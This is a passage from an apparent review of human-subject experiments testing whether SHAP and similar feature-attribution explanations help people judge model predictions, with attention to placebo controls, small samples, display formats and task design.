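In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online participants which of two models would predict Airbnb listing prices more accurately in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, then tested both in New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance for both models. The bars came from SHAP, from one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), or from a random number generator. The table shows how often participants chose the right model with each kind of bar.

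| Features in the data | SHAP | Random | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 52.6% | 49.5% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| 27, with some gaps | 69.5% | 60.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Both sets combined | 61.6% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 50.9% |

The placebo group, who saw random bars, should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.2% with 27 features. The display also showed each model's error on the listing, which participants were told not to rely on. Someone who always chose the model with the smaller error anyway would have been right on five of the ten questions with 19 features and six of the ten with 27. The placebo group's scores almost exactly match these rates. Without that group, a reader might have credited SHAP with the full difference between 50% and 69.5%.

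People shown SHAP values did 3.1 points better than the placebo group with 19 features and 9.3 points better with 27. Each group gave about 1,000 answers, so the standard error of these differences is a little over 2 points if we treat the answers as independent. The smaller gain could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. This is the best evidence among these experiments that people can use the information in SHAP values. However, people were choosing between models, and the benefit depended heavily on the data. Bars from the ridge model also contained real information, but with 27 features people did 13.5 points worse with them than with random bars.

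Prior beliefs can also make a placebo look effective. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) adapts Shapley values to explain how a search engine orders documents by their relevance to a query. Thirty participants read sets of five short passages without seeing the query. Using bar charts of how much individual words had contributed to the ranking, they tried to put the passages in the search engine's order and guess the query.

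The researchers scored the orderings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Random guessing would average zero. People with RankSHAP scored 0.56, which means they put 78% of pairs in the right order. People with random attributions still scored 0.23, or about 62% of pairs in the right order. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that participants relied on preconceived notions about the topics. For example, anyone who reads five passages about the side effects of a drug can guess the query and which passage answers it best.

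People shown random bars therefore reached about two fifths of the agreement that people reached with RankSHAP. The experiment had no group that saw the passages without bars, so we cannot tell whether the random bars misled people. Without an explanation, people might have scored above 0.23.

Beliefs also affect what people do with real SHAP values. After the first alert experiment, groups of students wrote about how they had reached their decisions. They took SHAP values that seemed sensible as evidence that the prediction was correct, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence score when the values seemed wrong. One group decided that the score was too low because the SHAP values counted a capital gain against a high income, which made no sense to them. The explanation rarely changed the students' initial beliefs.

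In this kind of reasoning, the displayed values influence the decision, but the person does not follow them. A long negative bar for capital gain made the students more inclined to predict a high income. Researchers who assumed that people move in the direction of the bars would get such a decision wrong. To predict it, they would need to know both the bars and what the person already believed about capital gains.

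In the second alert experiment, the researchers tried to account for such beliefs by first asking 20 other people how much each feature should count. They then tested whether SHAP values helped more when they matched these people's intuitions. They found no significant difference, but the estimate was so uncertain that either a large benefit or a large harm was possible. Using other people's intuitions probably added to the uncertainty, since participants can disagree about whether an explanation is sensible.

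### Small samples, poor displays and easy predictions

Defenders of SHAP can reply that these experiments may have missed a benefit because of too few participants, poor displays of the values, or tasks in which the prediction alone was enough.

Several of these studies were too small to rule out a benefit from SHAP. Cau and Spano's study had about 48 people per group, and its estimate leaned in SHAP's favor. Yao's study could not have detected a difference of a few points. In the second alert experiment, the 95% interval for SHAP's effect runs from half to 2.6 times the odds of a correct answer. Even the audit with 3,735 reviews can't rule out a benefit, because it split them among nine conditions. For the version of SHAP with the highest estimated accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, they could be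 right anywhere from 66% to 80% of the time with one.

The complaint does not apply to the first alert experiment, whose equivalence test ruled out a gain of 5 points. It also doesn't explain the result of Dinu and colleagues, who had the most participants and found a benefit on one of their two datasets.

Some evidence suggests that the way an explanation is displayed affects whether people follow the AI's advice. Yao also tested a version in which participants revealed the highlighted words three at a time, starting with the most influential. They moved toward the AI's wrong answers less often than when all the highlights appeared at once, although the statistical evidence for this difference was limited. Adding a warning that the AI might fail on satire or unfamiliar events further reduced agreement with wrong advice, but may also have reduced agreement with right advice. Spillner and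 colleagues presented the same kind of information as text and as bar charts, but inexperienced people followed the text almost regardless of whether the AI was right.

Still, people can read an ordinary SHAP bar chart. In the CoAX experiment, participants who saw signed SHAP values correctly predicted nearly 95% of the model's outputs on the forest data. The display in the audit also resembled the tools fraud analysts use, so if it was poor, many workplaces use poor displays too.

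The objection about tasks is the strongest. Participants in the alert experiments named the model's confidence score as their main evidence after the features themselves. The fraud analysts had the model's score in every comparison with SHAP, and participants in the loan study had the AI's prediction and confidence. A breakdown of the model's output adds little when people can already see that output as a single number.

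Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to avoid this. Participants studied explained examples, then predicted the model's output for new cases without explanations, so they could succeed only by learning something general. The model got half of the test cases wrong, so knowing the true answer did not help. LIME still improved participants' predictions on the income data, but the experiment did not include SHAP. Participants gave some of their best ratings to an explanation that combined four methods, but it improved their accuracy on those data by only 0.3 points.

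The experiment by Dinu and colleagues fits the same pattern. Its participants had no reliable prediction to copy when they compared the two models, and SHAP helped on one of the two datasets. Explanations may therefore be more useful for learning about a model or choosing between models than for deciding a single case. A company whose staff already have the model's score has reason to expect that showing them SHAP values will improve their decisions little. It also has reason to use the score as a baseline when testing whether those values predict what the staff decide.
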